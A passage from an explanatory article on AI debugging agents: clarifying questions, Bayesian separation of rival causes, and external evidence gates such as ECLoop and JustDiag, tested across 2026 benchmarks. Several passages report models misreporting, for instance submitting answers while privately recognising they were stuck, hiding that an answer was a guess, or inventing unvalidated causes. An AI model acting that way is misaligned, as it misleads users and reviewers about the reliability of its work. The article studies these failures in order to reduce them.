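On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 fell from 90.7% to 39.3%, and the other three fell further. (The paper's text gives slightly different best scores from its table, 12% for software and 38% for databases.)

The pass rates understate how well the models ask questions, because a model fails the whole task if it misses one blocker. With about four blockers per task, a model that spotted each one 80% of the time would still miss at least one in more than half the tasks. The share of blockers resolved is a fairer measure, though it was below 40% for every model on the software tasks.

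Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns into one score, Ask-F1, so that a model can't do well by asking about everything. If R is the share of blockers resolved and P is the share of questions that were relevant, the score is 2PR/(P + R). An agent that resolved four of five blockers by asking 50 questions, four of them relevant, would have R = 80% and P = 8%, for a score of 14.5%. The best score in the study was 57.5%, for Opus 4.6 on database tasks.

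When they failed, the GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 often did, and in 45% of the failures classed as "alignment" it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. This resembles the cases in which Opus 5 called an answer a guess in its notes but not in its reply.

Many of the gaps were invisible at the start. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written request. So an agent needs to reassess the report as it works. For example, it might read Tuesday's release, find that it included a migration, and only then know to ask whether the migration finished cleanly.

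An important limit of HiL-Bench as evidence about diagnosis is that its simulated human always knows the answer, because the missing information is mostly about what the user wants. The shop's owner knows what checkout should do but doesn't know where the 30 seconds go. A debugging agent will often have to investigate, or tell the owner how to, whereas an agent in HiL-Bench could just ask.

The models in the test are also several releases old. *CONTRA* (October 2026) used some newer ones, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5, and reports that methods which leave the decision to the model still often miss necessary questions.

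Training does seem to help models ask for missing information. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller open model with a reward for each question that addressed a blocker and a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated one. The model got better at asking and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, which suggests that it learned something more general than which facts database requests tend to omit.

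### Giving the job of noticing to a second agent

*Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested another approach, in which one agent explores and edits the code while a second watches its progress for signs of missing information. The test used SWE-bench Verified issues with details removed, and the agents could ask questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the issues, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask. The pair's result was close to the 70.8% solved by an agent with the full issue, a figure that comes from a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page.

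A blog post, *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), gives more of the paper's figures. An agent that couldn't ask questions solved 54.8% of the issues. The pair asked questions on 69% of the issues, about three per issue. Where the pair chose not to ask, it solved 77%, almost the same as the agent that couldn't ask solved on those issues, so it lost very little by not asking.

The pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages of the work, while the single agent asked 44% of its questions late. By then, an agent may already have committed to an approach and edited the wrong code.

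### One confidence number doesn't show what is missing

A low confidence rating isn't enough for a model to decide whether to ask a question, because "40% sure it's the pool" fits several situations that call for different replies. The owner may be able to say which payment method hangs. The agent may need permission to view the database's locks. Or the hangs may have stopped on Thursday without anyone keeping records, in which case nobody can establish the cause.

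*Don't Start What You Can't Finish* (Unlu, 2026) tested whether a model could tell such situations apart. The audit has eight families of tasks, each with four nearly identical versions. In one family, the model is given a table of gross and net revenue for the first three quarters of a year.

| Request | Right response |
|---|---|
| What is the net revenue for Q2? | Answer |
| What is the revenue for Q2? | Ask whether the user means gross or net |
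| Update the Q2 figure in the spreadsheet (which the model can't open) | Request access |
| Using only the table, what will Q4 net revenue be? | Say that it can't be done |

With an ordinary prompt, the model answered 10 of the 24 requests that called for a different response. When the prompt listed the four possible responses, the model answered only 2 of them and chose the right response for 22. A third prompt gave the same list and also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. With that prompt, the model answered none of the 24, but it chose the right response for only 14. It detected that something was wrong, but when its confidence was low it tended to respond that the task couldn't be done, even where asking a question or requesting access would have solved the problem.

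This evidence is thin because Unlu tested only one model on 32 items. The correct labels were also visible in the same session, so the scores are upper limits on what the model can do. The explanation is still plausible, since a single number can't show what kind of gap there is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) gives it some support, with prompts that separated confidence in the next action from uncertainty about the request leading to better clarification on several benchmarks.

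When debugging, users can list the options in the prompt. The shop's owner could write, "If you can't tell, say whether you need an answer from me, access to something, or a record that may no longer exist."

### Working from a list of gaps

A model can also call a report complete and then list what it lacks. BRQGen, the system that Sungur and colleagues built for bug trackers, avoids this contradiction by using an ordinary program, not the model, to decide whether a report is sufficient. The model lists each missing or ambiguous item, explains why it matters and rates its severity as low, medium or high. The program marks the report sufficient if the list is empty and insufficient otherwise. The model then writes one question per gap. After the reporter replies, it checks the answers and may write questions about new gaps they expose, for up to five rounds.

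The researchers tested it with three fast, inexpensive models on 427 reports where maintainers had needed more information. The generated questions covered 35% to 52% of the 1,073 questions the maintainers had asked, nearly all of them in the first round. The models did better on questions that the project's report form already covers than on questions specific to the bug.

The models were much worse at judging whether a report was complete. The test also included 429 complete reports, meaning that developers had fixed the bug without the reporter adding anything. The models flagged at least 98% of the incomplete reports but recognised at most 17% of the complete ones, so they did only slightly better than a rule that called every report incomplete. One model recognised just one of the 429 complete reports.

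The problem is the rule that any gap makes a report incomplete, because a careful reader can always find something else to ask. When the researchers counted only high-severity gaps, the models recognised between 48% and 67% of the complete reports as complete and still flagged at least 81% of the incomplete ones. The best model's coverage of the maintainers' questions fell only from 52% to 48%. The researchers tried this threshold after seeing the first results, so it needs a new test. They also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and leaving it on might have improved the verdicts.

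### The cost of needless questions

Some good evidence supports the complaint that assistants keep asking questions when they don't need to. BRQGen would have questioned most reporters whose bug reports were already good enough. It also usually kept asking after it had covered everything the maintainers wanted to know. Some of the extra questions may have been useful, since maintainers don't think of everything, but each one takes up the reporter's time.

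Asking more questions doesn't reliably improve results. In *Ask or Assume?*, the model Kimi K2.6 asked almost nine questions per issue, nearly three times as many as Sonnet 4.5, and solved exactly the same share of issues. *Asking What Matters* found that performance often levelled off or fell as the number of questions grew, possibly because irrelevant answers distract the agent using them. The paper's own small model, trained to ask about things that affect the fix and that users can answer, matched GPT-5's results with 3.0 questions per issue, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Both studies used simulated users, so neither measured how quickly a real person loses patience.

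This is an argument for choosing better questions, since the same evidence shows that agents do much worse when they can't ask at all. A question is worth sending if its possible answers would lead to different next steps. In the shop example, "Does it hang with every payment method?" is worth sending because a hang that affects only card payments would mean checking the card provider first.

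## Separating rival causes before choosing one

Even after the shop's owner has answered every useful question, several causes may still fit. A model or a person can narrow them down by repeating five steps:

1. List the causes that fit everything observed so far.
2. Write down what each cause predicts for the checks available.
3. Run the check on which those predictions differ most, allowing for its cost.
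4. Raise the probability of the causes that predicted the result, and lower the others.
5. Repeat until one cause is likely enough to act on.

The predictions for each cause have to come before the check, because once the result is in, it is easy to explain how the favourite cause could have produced it.

### The checkout example in numbers

Suppose an engineer who knows similar shops gives each cause of the hang a starting probability, called a prior. For each check, the engineer also estimates a likelihood for each cause, which is how probable a particular result would be if that cause were the real one. To update, the engineer multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The numbers below are illustrative.

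| | Pool | Payment | DNS | Lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of a spike in pool waiting time | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Probability after seeing the spike | **0.54** | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Likelihood of a trace showing a wait on the payment call | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Probability after seeing only the trace | 0.07 | **0.89** | 0.02 | 0.03 |

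The engineer first looks at a graph of how long requests wait for a database connection and finds a spike during the hangs. To update the probability that the connection pool is the cause, the engineer multiplies its prior probability, 0.40, by the probability of seeing the spike if the pool is the cause, 0.9, which gives 0.36. The products for all four possible causes add up to 0.67, so the pool's new probability is 0.36/0.67, or about 0.54.

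The spike adds only a little support for the diagnosis, even though it looks like proof, because the rival causes would produce it too. If checkout holds its database connection while it waits for a slow payment provider, other requests have to queue for the remaining connections. Queries stuck behind a lock also tie up connections.

Suppose the engineer starts again from the priors and looks at a trace, a timed record of each step in one request. The trace shows that the 30 seconds in a slow checkout were spent on the payment call, after the name lookup had finished. The probability that the payment provider is the cause rises from 0.30 to 0.89. This result doesn't depend much on the prior. Even if the engineer had started at only 0.10, the trace would have raised the probability to 0.67.

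With both results in hand, the provider would be at 0.84, a little lower because the spike favoured the pool. (This assumes that, for any given cause, one result doesn't affect the likelihood of the other, which is only roughly true.)

### Confirming and discriminating checks

The graph was a confirming check for the pool, meaning a check for something the favoured cause predicts, whether or not its rivals predict it too. The spike is only about 1.3 times as likely under the pool as under the lock. The trace was a discriminating check, because its result is 18 times as likely under a slow payment provider as under any other cause on the list.

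A confirming check can still be useful, mostly when it fails. If the graph had shown no spike, the probability that the pool was the cause would have dropped from 0.40 to 0.12, and the payment provider would have become the most likely cause at 0.45.

Checks can be compared before running them by calculating how often the best guess would be right afterwards. Each possible result has a largest product of prior and likelihood among the causes, and the sum of these products is the probability that the best guess is right. For the graph, the largest product is 0.36 if there is a spike and 0.15 if there isn't, for a total of 0.51.

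| Check | Chance that the best guess is right afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| Pool waiting time: spike or no spike | 0.51 |
| Trace: payment call or something else | 0.65 |
| Trace: which of the four steps took the time | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that each cause shows up in its own step 90% of the time. It uses the same trace as the row above, so most of the improvement comes from asking a better question about the trace. If the answer to "Is it the payment call?" is no, that answer doesn't distinguish between the other three causes.

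Tracing might require a new release, while the graph may already be on a dashboard, so it is sensible to look at the graph first. However, a spike in the graph is not enough reason to close the ticket.

The priors in this example add up to 1, which leaves no room for a cause that nobody has thought of, such as the slow proxy from the earlier example. Suppose the engineer sets aside 0.10 for "something else", scales down the other priors to match, and estimates that an unlisted cause would produce the same trace half the time. The probability that the payment provider is the cause then rises to 0.75 rather than 0.89.

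### How professional developers do it

For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed seven developers debugging their own projects and analysed recordings of five others who stream their work online. Together the 12 developers worked on 17 tasks over 11 hours. On average, they spent 12% of their time reproducing the problem, 57% working out what was happening, 13% writing a fix and 18% checking it. In nine of the tasks, a developer tested a fix and then had to go back to investigating.

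Those figures support putting in most of the effort before the edit. But the developers didn't openly follow the five steps above. None stated a formal hypothesis. They voiced loose suspicions, often too vague to test, and tried to learn just enough about the code to fix the bug.

One developer suspected four possible causes of the same bug: conflicting components, a fault in submitting the form, a parser on the server and a connection problem. To avoid jumping to conclusions, the developer didn't test any of these right away, and instead worked through the application from the web page towards the server. The cause was a single TypeScript operator, which was more specific than any of the four suspicions.

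Another was chasing a deadlock in an operating-system kernel with over a million lines of code, less than 5% of which was familiar. This developer spent 52 minutes finding the change that had introduced the bug, using a tool called git bisect. It takes a version that works and a version that fails, tests one halfway between them, and repeats with whichever half must contain the change. Every test discriminates, though nobody has to name a cause. (The latest patch turned out to have fixed the bug already.)

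The shop could similarly put Monday's version back on one server. If checkouts stop hanging on that server but not on the others, something in the new code is probably responsible. If they still hang there, a lock in the shared database or a problem at the payment provider becomes more likely.

The written procedure is therefore tidier than what experts do. Asking a model for it is still useful, partly because a reader can see which causes the model listed and what it predicted. Li and Coblenz had to ask developers to think aloud to get that information. Their percentages are rough because the sample is small, some observations ended before the bug was fixed, and thinking aloud may have changed how the developers worked.

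### Agents that stay where they started looking

*DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many machines. Each agent received the original bug report, any attached logs or other files, and the code from before the fix. It had to name the blocks of code that caused the failure, but not repair them. Three people had used the real fix to mark the blocks responsible for each bug. The researchers ran each of 17 combinations of model and agent software three times per bug.

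GPT-6 Astra did best. On average it found 86% of the faulty files but 73% of the faulty blocks, and more than half of the blocks it named weren't faulty. Claude Opus 5.5 found 72% of the faulty blocks.

Among bugs with no usable stack trace, Astra found 95% of the faulty blocks when the bug report named a faulty method, but 66% when it named no faulty code at all. The checkout message also names no faulty code.

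Jiang and colleagues attribute many of the failures to what they call tunnel vision, in which an agent finds a plausible explanation early and keeps elaborating on it. In one bug from ZooKeeper, a program that keeps groups of machines coordinated, the machines ended up with different data after electing a new leader. Much of the bug report was about elections, so agents often narrowed their search to the folder that handles them. The key fault was one folder up, in shutdown code that kept old data in memory across a restart. Keyword searches in the narrower folder could not find the right file, and the agents reached a coherent but wrong diagnosis.

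A second ZooKeeper bug shows the difference between the two kinds of check. Both the successful and the failed runs opened the log that contained the decisive error. The successful runs searched it for the word "Exception", while the failed runs jumped to particular line numbers or searched for messages about elections. Election messages are likely to appear in such a system's log whatever the cause of the bug, so finding them doesn't help tell one cause from another.

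The benchmark's main statistic on this habit is weaker evidence than the examples. In 124 runs with usable records, the researchers counted how often the final diagnosis named only files other than the first two the agent opened. This happened in 26 runs, including 9 of the 80 successful ones. So agents rarely started in the wrong place and still got the right answer.

But the same counts mean that 17 of the 44 unsuccessful runs moved on from their first files, a higher share than among the successful runs. Staying with the first files is often correct because the agent happened to start in the right place. The figures show that recovery is rare, but not that lock-in explains most failures. Most of these runs also used OpenCode, an agent program that the main test paired only with two older models.

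The diagnoses were also unstable. The researchers called a bug "flaky" if the share of faulty blocks found varied by more than 20 percentage points across the three attempts. Astra had 12% flaky bugs, GPT-5.5 had 19%, and the least stable models had 30%. Without a stack trace, GPT-5.5's rate was 29% when the bug report named no faulty code and 12% when it named a faulty method.

Users can quickly test a diagnosis by asking the same question again in a new session. If the model names the pool once and the lock the next time, the evidence hasn't established which one caused the bug. Getting the same answer twice proves much less, since a model can repeat a familiar guess.

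The agents were instructed to avoid long tests and networked services. They mostly had to reason from code and logs, so they couldn't run some of the experiments that would have separated the causes.

### More checking doesn't help if the checks don't discriminate

In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied how agents investigate faults in microservices, the small programs that together run a large website. A fault in one service often causes symptoms in another that depends on it. The researchers collected 5,000 investigations of 500 deliberately introduced faults and mapped the path each fault had taken from cause to symptom. Two of the researchers then classified all 154 failures of one agent, ThinkDepth.ai, which the team had run with two models.

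The agent anchored, keeping an early idea despite later evidence against it, in 28% of the failures with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 35% of those with Qwen3.5-Plus. It invented a cause in 82% of the failures with Sonnet and 20% of those with Qwen. The researchers counted a cause as invented if the agent reported a state outside the list it had to choose from, which left no way to validate the claim.

These are shares of failed runs only. Sonnet failed on 50 of the 500 faults and Qwen on 104, so invented causes appeared in about 41 of Sonnet's runs and 21 of Qwen's. The figures don't show how often the same habits occurred in runs that reached the right answer.

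Failed investigations took more rounds of queries than successful ones, averaging 38 compared with about 31 for Sonnet, and 51 compared with 43 for Qwen. This may be because harder faults take longer to investigate. Successful runs more often followed up on the evidence they had just retrieved, while failed runs tended to move on to unrelated services.

An agent could give the correct answer but explain it poorly. Lu and colleagues scored how well each agent reconstructed the links by which the fault had spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the runs where agents named the right service, none averaged above 0.67.

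The comparison also included an agent called GoS that did write down its hypotheses at the start, but then tested only the most credible one, with at most three retrieval steps. It named the right service 48% of the time, compared with 78% to 80% for the three best agents running on the same model. The agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of testing only one hypothesis, but it suggests that listing possible causes may not help much if most of them go untested.

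*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes CogniGent, a system that picks out several suspicious pieces of code and writes a hypothesis about how each might cause the bug. A separate agent investigates each promising hypothesis by following the calls from the suspicious code to other code. Another agent then judges how well the evidence supports each hypothesis.

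The CogniGent paper opens with a bug in the database HBase. HBase makes a safety copy before restoring a table and should delete that copy after a successful rollback, but it didn't. The code raised an error after the rollback had succeeded, so it never reached the line that calls the function for deleting copies. That function was the obvious suspect, but it worked correctly. An ordinary text search ranked the faulty method 87th, and CogniGent ranked it first.

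The researchers ran the system on 591 bug reports from 15 Java systems, then removed its parts one at a time. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the faulty code is nearer the top of the list.

| Version of CogniGent | Score for files | Score for methods |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.407 | 0.226 |
| Without hypotheses | 0.379 | 0.195 |
| With hypotheses, but without investigating them | 0.360 | 0.183 |
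| Without the final judge | 0.392 | 0.216 |

Listing causes without investigating them did slightly worse than investigating without a list. The differences are modest, and even the complete system ranked a faulty file first for only 37% of the bugs. The system mostly tests each hypothesis separately, so it doesn't look specifically for evidence that would distinguish between them. The scores measure how highly it ranks the faulty code, so they don't show whether considering rival causes makes a model's stated confidence more accurate.

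### When a wrong idea takes hold

Agents can ruin their chances of completing a task long before anything visibly goes wrong. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this by restarting failed runs partway through. They restored the exact files and conversation after a given step, let the agent continue from there many times, and counted how often it succeeded. Repeating this at many steps showed where the agent's chances fell.

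The experiments used tasks from SWE-bench Verified that a small open model, Qwen3.6-27B, solved in two to six of eight attempts, so each failed run had started with a real chance of success. The main study covers 47 failed runs, averaging 331 restarts each.

The largest fall typically came 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit. The step where it happened usually looked harmless. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading, though reading made up 75% of all steps. The conclusion the agent draws from what it reads seems to be what matters.

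One run involved a proxy failure in requests, a Python library for fetching web pages.

| Step (of 61) | What the agent did | Restarts from there that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Decided that a security fix in Python's address-parsing code explained the failure | 6 of 16 |
| 25 | Wrote a script to test that idea | 2 of 24 |
| 35 | Applied a fix based on the idea, its first edit | 1 of 16 |

The researchers place the point of no return at step 29, six steps before the agent changed any code. The run produced no explicit failure signal after the edit, such as a failing test, so a user waiting for an error message would have had no warning.

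The agent's chance of success was still 6 in 16 after it stated the wrong idea, but fell when it wrote a script to test that idea. This may be because the script checked only for evidence that supported the idea. A script built around one explanation can show that the security fix changes how Python reads an address without showing that this change breaks the proxy. Running the failing request with and without the security fix would have been a better test, because the results should differ only if the idea is right.

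These samples are too small to single out one step with much confidence. In simulations, the full method identified the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. The evidence is stronger in a run on the plotting library matplotlib, where successful restarts fell from 9 of 32 to none of 32 when the agent turned to the wrong class with an ordinary file search.

Shen and colleagues classified 30 of the 47 failures as gradual, meaning the chance of success fell over many steps rather than at a single moment. They found a similar pattern with a second model from the same family, but both models are small and the main one ran with its step-by-step thinking switched off. Stronger models may recover more easily.

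Starting over can help. When the researchers restarted 30 runs at points where their measurements favoured it, 39% of the new attempts succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% for carrying on. But they needed hundreds of restarts to find those points, and they calculated that always restarting at step 10 would have made results worse. A user can reasonably start over when a check has ruled out the cause the model gave. Including the observations in the new session but leaving out the old diagnosis should make the model less likely to defend it.

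### Prompts that ask for the procedure

Anthropic publishes a sample instruction for coding agents that tells the model never to speculate about code it hasn't opened, and to read any file the user mentions before answering. This is good basic advice that would prevent a model from blaming a migration script it had never read. But reading the code doesn't separate causes that all fit it. The agents that got stuck in ZooKeeper's election folder had opened plenty of files. In the shop's case, the code could show that checkout uses both a connection pool and a payment provider, but not which of them was slow on a particular afternoon.

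Another option is to ask the model for the evidence for and against each cause. Asking what counts against the pool makes the model look for facts that don't fit that explanation, and asking the same about the lock and the provider makes the explanations comparable.

A short template can combine this request with the five steps:

> List the causes that fit this report, including "something else". For each, give the evidence for and against it, and what we should see if it is the real cause. Then suggest the easiest check whose result would best tell them apart, and say what each result would mean. Don't propose a fix until I send you the result.

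Here is what a good answer might contain for the shop:

| Cause | For | Against | Where a slow checkout would spend the 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | A new release can hold connections longer. | Other pages that use the database should hang too, and the owner mentions only checkout. | Waiting for a connection |
| Payment provider | Checkout may be the only page that calls it. | Nothing links the provider to Tuesday's deploy. | In the payment call, after the name lookup |
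| DNS | A time limit followed by a second attempt fits "hangs, then works". | The release would probably have to look up a new name, or a name server would have to have failed that day. | In the name lookup |
| Lock | The deploy may have included a migration. | A lock held continuously would block every checkout, not just some. | Inside a query |
| Something else | The report is only two sentences long. | There is nothing specific to test yet. | Somewhere else, or spread over several steps |

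Filling in the column of evidence against each cause leads to a question missing from the original report, which is whether other pages that use the same pool ever hang. If they never do, the pool is a less likely cause. The owner can check this in a minute without a trace.

Lu and colleagues tested prompts with a similar purpose. Their add-on, DiagGuard, has the agent review common mistakes before it starts, gives it an overview of the available data, and makes it reconcile its draft answer with the evidence before finishing. DiagGuard raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all 14 combinations of agent, model and test set. In a more detailed test on 400 incidents, repeated five times, accuracy rose from 43.5% to 52.5%. Without the data overview, the review and the final check raised it by about four points.

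So prompting can improve diagnoses, but DiagGuard doesn't test the template above. An agent can fill in every column and still choose a check that favours its first guess. It may also ignore the instruction to wait before proposing a fix, so enforcing that instruction takes a rule outside the model.

### Debug Mode in Cursor

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, introduced a Debug Mode in December 2025 that follows much of this procedure. The user describes the bug, and the agent reads the code and writes several hypotheses. It then adds logging to the program and asks the user to reproduce the bug. After reading the logs, it proposes a fix and asks the user to try again. If the bug is gone, the agent removes the logging; otherwise, it can add more and repeat the process.

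It helps that the agent gathers evidence from the running program before changing the program's behavior, but that evidence separates the hypotheses only if the agent puts the logging in the right places. In the shop's case, a single log line recording the wait for a database connection would have the same weakness as the graph. Log lines before and after each of the four steps would serve the same purpose as the trace.

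There doesn't appear to be an independent test comparing Debug Mode with Cursor's ordinary agent on the same bugs. The results for CogniGent and DiagGuard make it plausible that the design helps, but they come from different systems and tasks.

Debug Mode also works best when the user can trigger the bug on demand. The shop's owner can't, because checkout hangs intermittently on the live servers. The shop would have to release the extra logging, wait for a customer to hit the problem, and give the agent the log from that checkout.

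## Holding back edits until the evidence is in

An agent can easily ignore a prompt, and a prompt can't establish whether the agent investigated anything. The agent can write "I've checked everything that calls this function" whether or not it opened any files. The template for separating rival causes has this weakness, and Debug Mode may too, depending on how strictly Cursor enforces its steps.

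With an evidence gate, a program outside the model enforces the rule by holding back an edit or a conclusion until specified observations are on record.

### How ECLoop decides whether an edit can go ahead

*Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate called ECLoop that sits between a coding agent and the code. The agent can read files, search and run diagnostic commands freely. The gate applies only when the agent tries to edit source code or submit a finished patch.

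1. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the issue and an outline of the code, and lists what the agent should observe before each kind of commitment. A condition may name only a role at first, such as "the callers of the function to be edited".
2. An ordinary program matches these roles to real functions and files, partly by using a map of which functions call which. It drops any condition it can't match. Some matches have to wait until the agent proposes an edit, because only then is it clear whose callers matter.
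3. As the agent works, the program turns each command and its output into a record of what the agent viewed, searched for and ran. A condition is met when the required event appears in this record. The agent's own claim that it looked doesn't count.
4. The agent sees the list of unmet conditions as it works.
5. When the agent proposes an edit, ECLoop checks the conditions that apply to that edit. If any are unmet, it postpones the edit and returns the missing items.
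6. ECLoop holds the same edit back at most three times. After that it lets the edit through, but keeps a record of the conditions that were still unmet.

Suppose an agent blames the shop's connection pool and proposes to edit the function through which checkout gets its database connection. The conditions might look like this:

| Before this edit, the agent should have… | What the log must contain |
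|---|---|
| read the function | A command that displayed its lines |
| read the code that calls it | Commands that displayed each caller |
| read Tuesday's changes | The relevant output from the version history |
| seen the failure | A run in which checkout took about 30 seconds |

The agent has read only the function, so ECLoop holds the edit and returns the other three items. When the agent opens the callers, it finds that checkout takes a connection before contacting the payment provider and keeps it until the provider answers. A slow provider could therefore exhaust the pool, which gives the agent a reason to reconsider. But the agent can't trigger the hang. If it keeps proposing the same edit, ECLoop lets the fourth attempt through, with "no slow checkout observed" on record for the reviewer.

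These conditions test only whether the agent looked for evidence, so an agent could meet all four and still lack the evidence to tell whether the pool or the provider is the cause. A team could add a stricter rule, such as no edits to the checkout code until the log contains a timed trace of a slow checkout. Xu and colleagues connected ECLoop to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, through a hook that intercepts proposed actions, and a team could presumably enforce its own rule through the same hook.

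### Results on 500 tasks

Xu and colleagues ran two models in two agent programs on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, with and without the gate.

| Agent program and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Tasks gained / lost | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax-M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 / 9 | −6.2% |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 / 9 | −12.1% |
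| Codex CLI, MiniMax-M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 / 10 | −1.4% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 / 16 | −5.4% |

The token counts include the call that writes the conditions. Xu and colleagues think the gate saves tokens by turning agents away from unproductive edits early. They attribute the lost tasks under mini-swe-agent to edits that went through after being held three times. But the agent solved the same tasks without the gate, so this can't be the whole explanation. The interruptions or chance may also have played a part.

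When the researchers had each model criticise and revise its own finished patch up to three times, scores under mini-swe-agent fell slightly, to 74.0% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 54.8% for GPT-5-mini.

They also tested ECLoop with parts removed, using GPT-5-mini on a random 100 tasks. The full version solved 68. The agent solved 63 when it saw no list of missing evidence, 58 when it saw the list but nothing held back its edits, and 58 when a plain-language summary replaced the structured conditions. Differences of this size on 100 tasks could be partly luck, but they suggest that the conditions work better as an enforced rule than as advice.

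### What the gate can't guarantee

ECLoop depends on a clear issue, and the issues in SWE-bench Verified are clearer than most. The shop's message names no function, file or error, so a model would have little to build conditions from. "Find out where the 30 seconds go" may not match anything in the code, and ECLoop would then drop it. The gate is therefore probably weakest on the vague reports that are most likely to lead to a confabulated diagnosis. The model that drives the agent also writes the conditions, so it may overlook the same thing in both tasks.

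An agent can also look at the right evidence and misread it. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) examined 24 bugs that an agent called PatchAgent had failed to fix in ten attempts each. In nine of them, the model looked at the correct line early but then edited something else. A gate that required the model to view that line before editing would not have blocked those edits.

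The scores measure whether patches pass tests, and nobody graded the agents' explanations of the bugs. The tests have faults too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February. Its engineers audited 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned. Every leading model OpenAI examined could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task details from memory. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

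About 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, are flawed. If none of them can be solved fairly, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, so a score of 80.6% is hard to interpret on its own. The comparison with and without ECLoop is more reliable because both versions used the same model and the same tests.

### Leaving a case open

An agent can also commit to a cause without editing code, by declaring the case solved. JustDiag, the data-centre system that left an incident marked as stalled, has a rule for this. In Bi and colleagues' design, specialised agents collect observations, test the claims attached to each hypothesis, and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking sufficient evidence. A coordinator ranks the hypotheses by support minus contradiction and records conflicts, missing evidence and the next checks to run.

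| Final state | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Resolved | One hypothesis has strong support, with no important conflict and no deciding evidence missing. |
| Provisionally resolved | One hypothesis is clearly ahead, with minor doubts. |
| Need more evidence | The case isn't settled, but useful checks remain. |
| Stalled | The conflicts persist or the useful checks have run out. |

The shop's case would start at "need more evidence", because someone can still time a slow checkout. One weakness of the ranking is that a spike in pool waiting time could count as support for the pool, even though a lock would also cause it. Bi and colleagues say the score isn't a probability.

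They compared JustDiag with the same system minus the justification record, on 66 real incidents:

| | JustDiag | Without the record |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the diagnosis | 57.7 | 51.0 |
| Score for the process | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Completed cases | 62 | 65 |
| Average time | 457 s | 316 s |
| Average tokens | 218,000 | 154,000 |

Diagnoses improved moderately, but with three fewer completed cases, 45% more time and 42% more tokens. GPT-5.4 scored both the diagnoses and the process, using engineers' written accounts as the reference for the diagnoses. The gain in the diagnosis score is better evidence than the process score, because the process score rewards handling alternatives and exposing uncertainty, which is what the record is designed to do.

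It is less clear whether JustDiag left the right cases open, because Bi and colleagues describe only one of them in detail. In a smaller trial on ten incidents, removing the competition between hypotheses raised the diagnosis score slightly, from 53.6 to 55.8. Removing the links to evidence lowered the process score from 53.8 to 35.4, but lowered the diagnosis score only from 53.6 to 49.1. Ten incidents are too few to settle either point, though the second result fits the idea that a model can write a reasonable-sounding diagnosis with very little evidence attached.

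### Dismissing a bug on a plausible story

A model can also rule out a cause too soon. Static analysers, which look for errors in code without running it, produce many false alarms, and some teams use language models to filter them out. Dismissing a warning is harder to justify than confirming a bug, because one run of the program can show that the bug exists, while a dismissal implies that no run could ever trigger it.

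Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, give an example from an Android audio driver. The driver copies values into a list with room for 16 and first checks that the requested number isn't above 16, so a warning about this code looks like a false alarm. But the number is a 64-bit value that can be negative, and the driver cuts it down to 32 bits after the check. The value −(2³² − 17) passes because it is negative, then becomes 17, and the driver writes past the end of the list. Human reviewers and a filter based on a language model had both overlooked this bug.

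The Evident system has the model write a small program, called a harness, that sets up enough of the driver for a formal analyser to examine the suspicious code. The analyser accounts for every value the inputs could take and determines whether the error is possible. Evident also checks the harness, because the model could add an assumption of its own, such as that the input is always between 0 and 16. It dismisses a warning only if the harness passes these checks and the analyser rules out the error.

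The researchers tested it on 200 warnings, of which 40 were real bugs. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

| Method | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evident | 102 | 0 | 71.0% |
| BugLens, where the model decides | 127 | 14 | 76.5% |
| Codex, where the model decides | 124 | 18 | 73.0% |
| Codex with instructions to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 76.0% |

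The cautious instructions helped, but Codex still dismissed more than a quarter of the real bugs. Evident has the lowest accuracy because it keeps more false alarms. Compared with BugLens, it leaves 25 more false alarms to inspect but also keeps 14 more real bugs, so it is the better choice if missing a bug is worse than making about two needless inspections.

Li and colleagues also showed GPT-5.5 the analyser's results and let it make the final decision. The model dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it reasoned incorrectly about how C handles integers.

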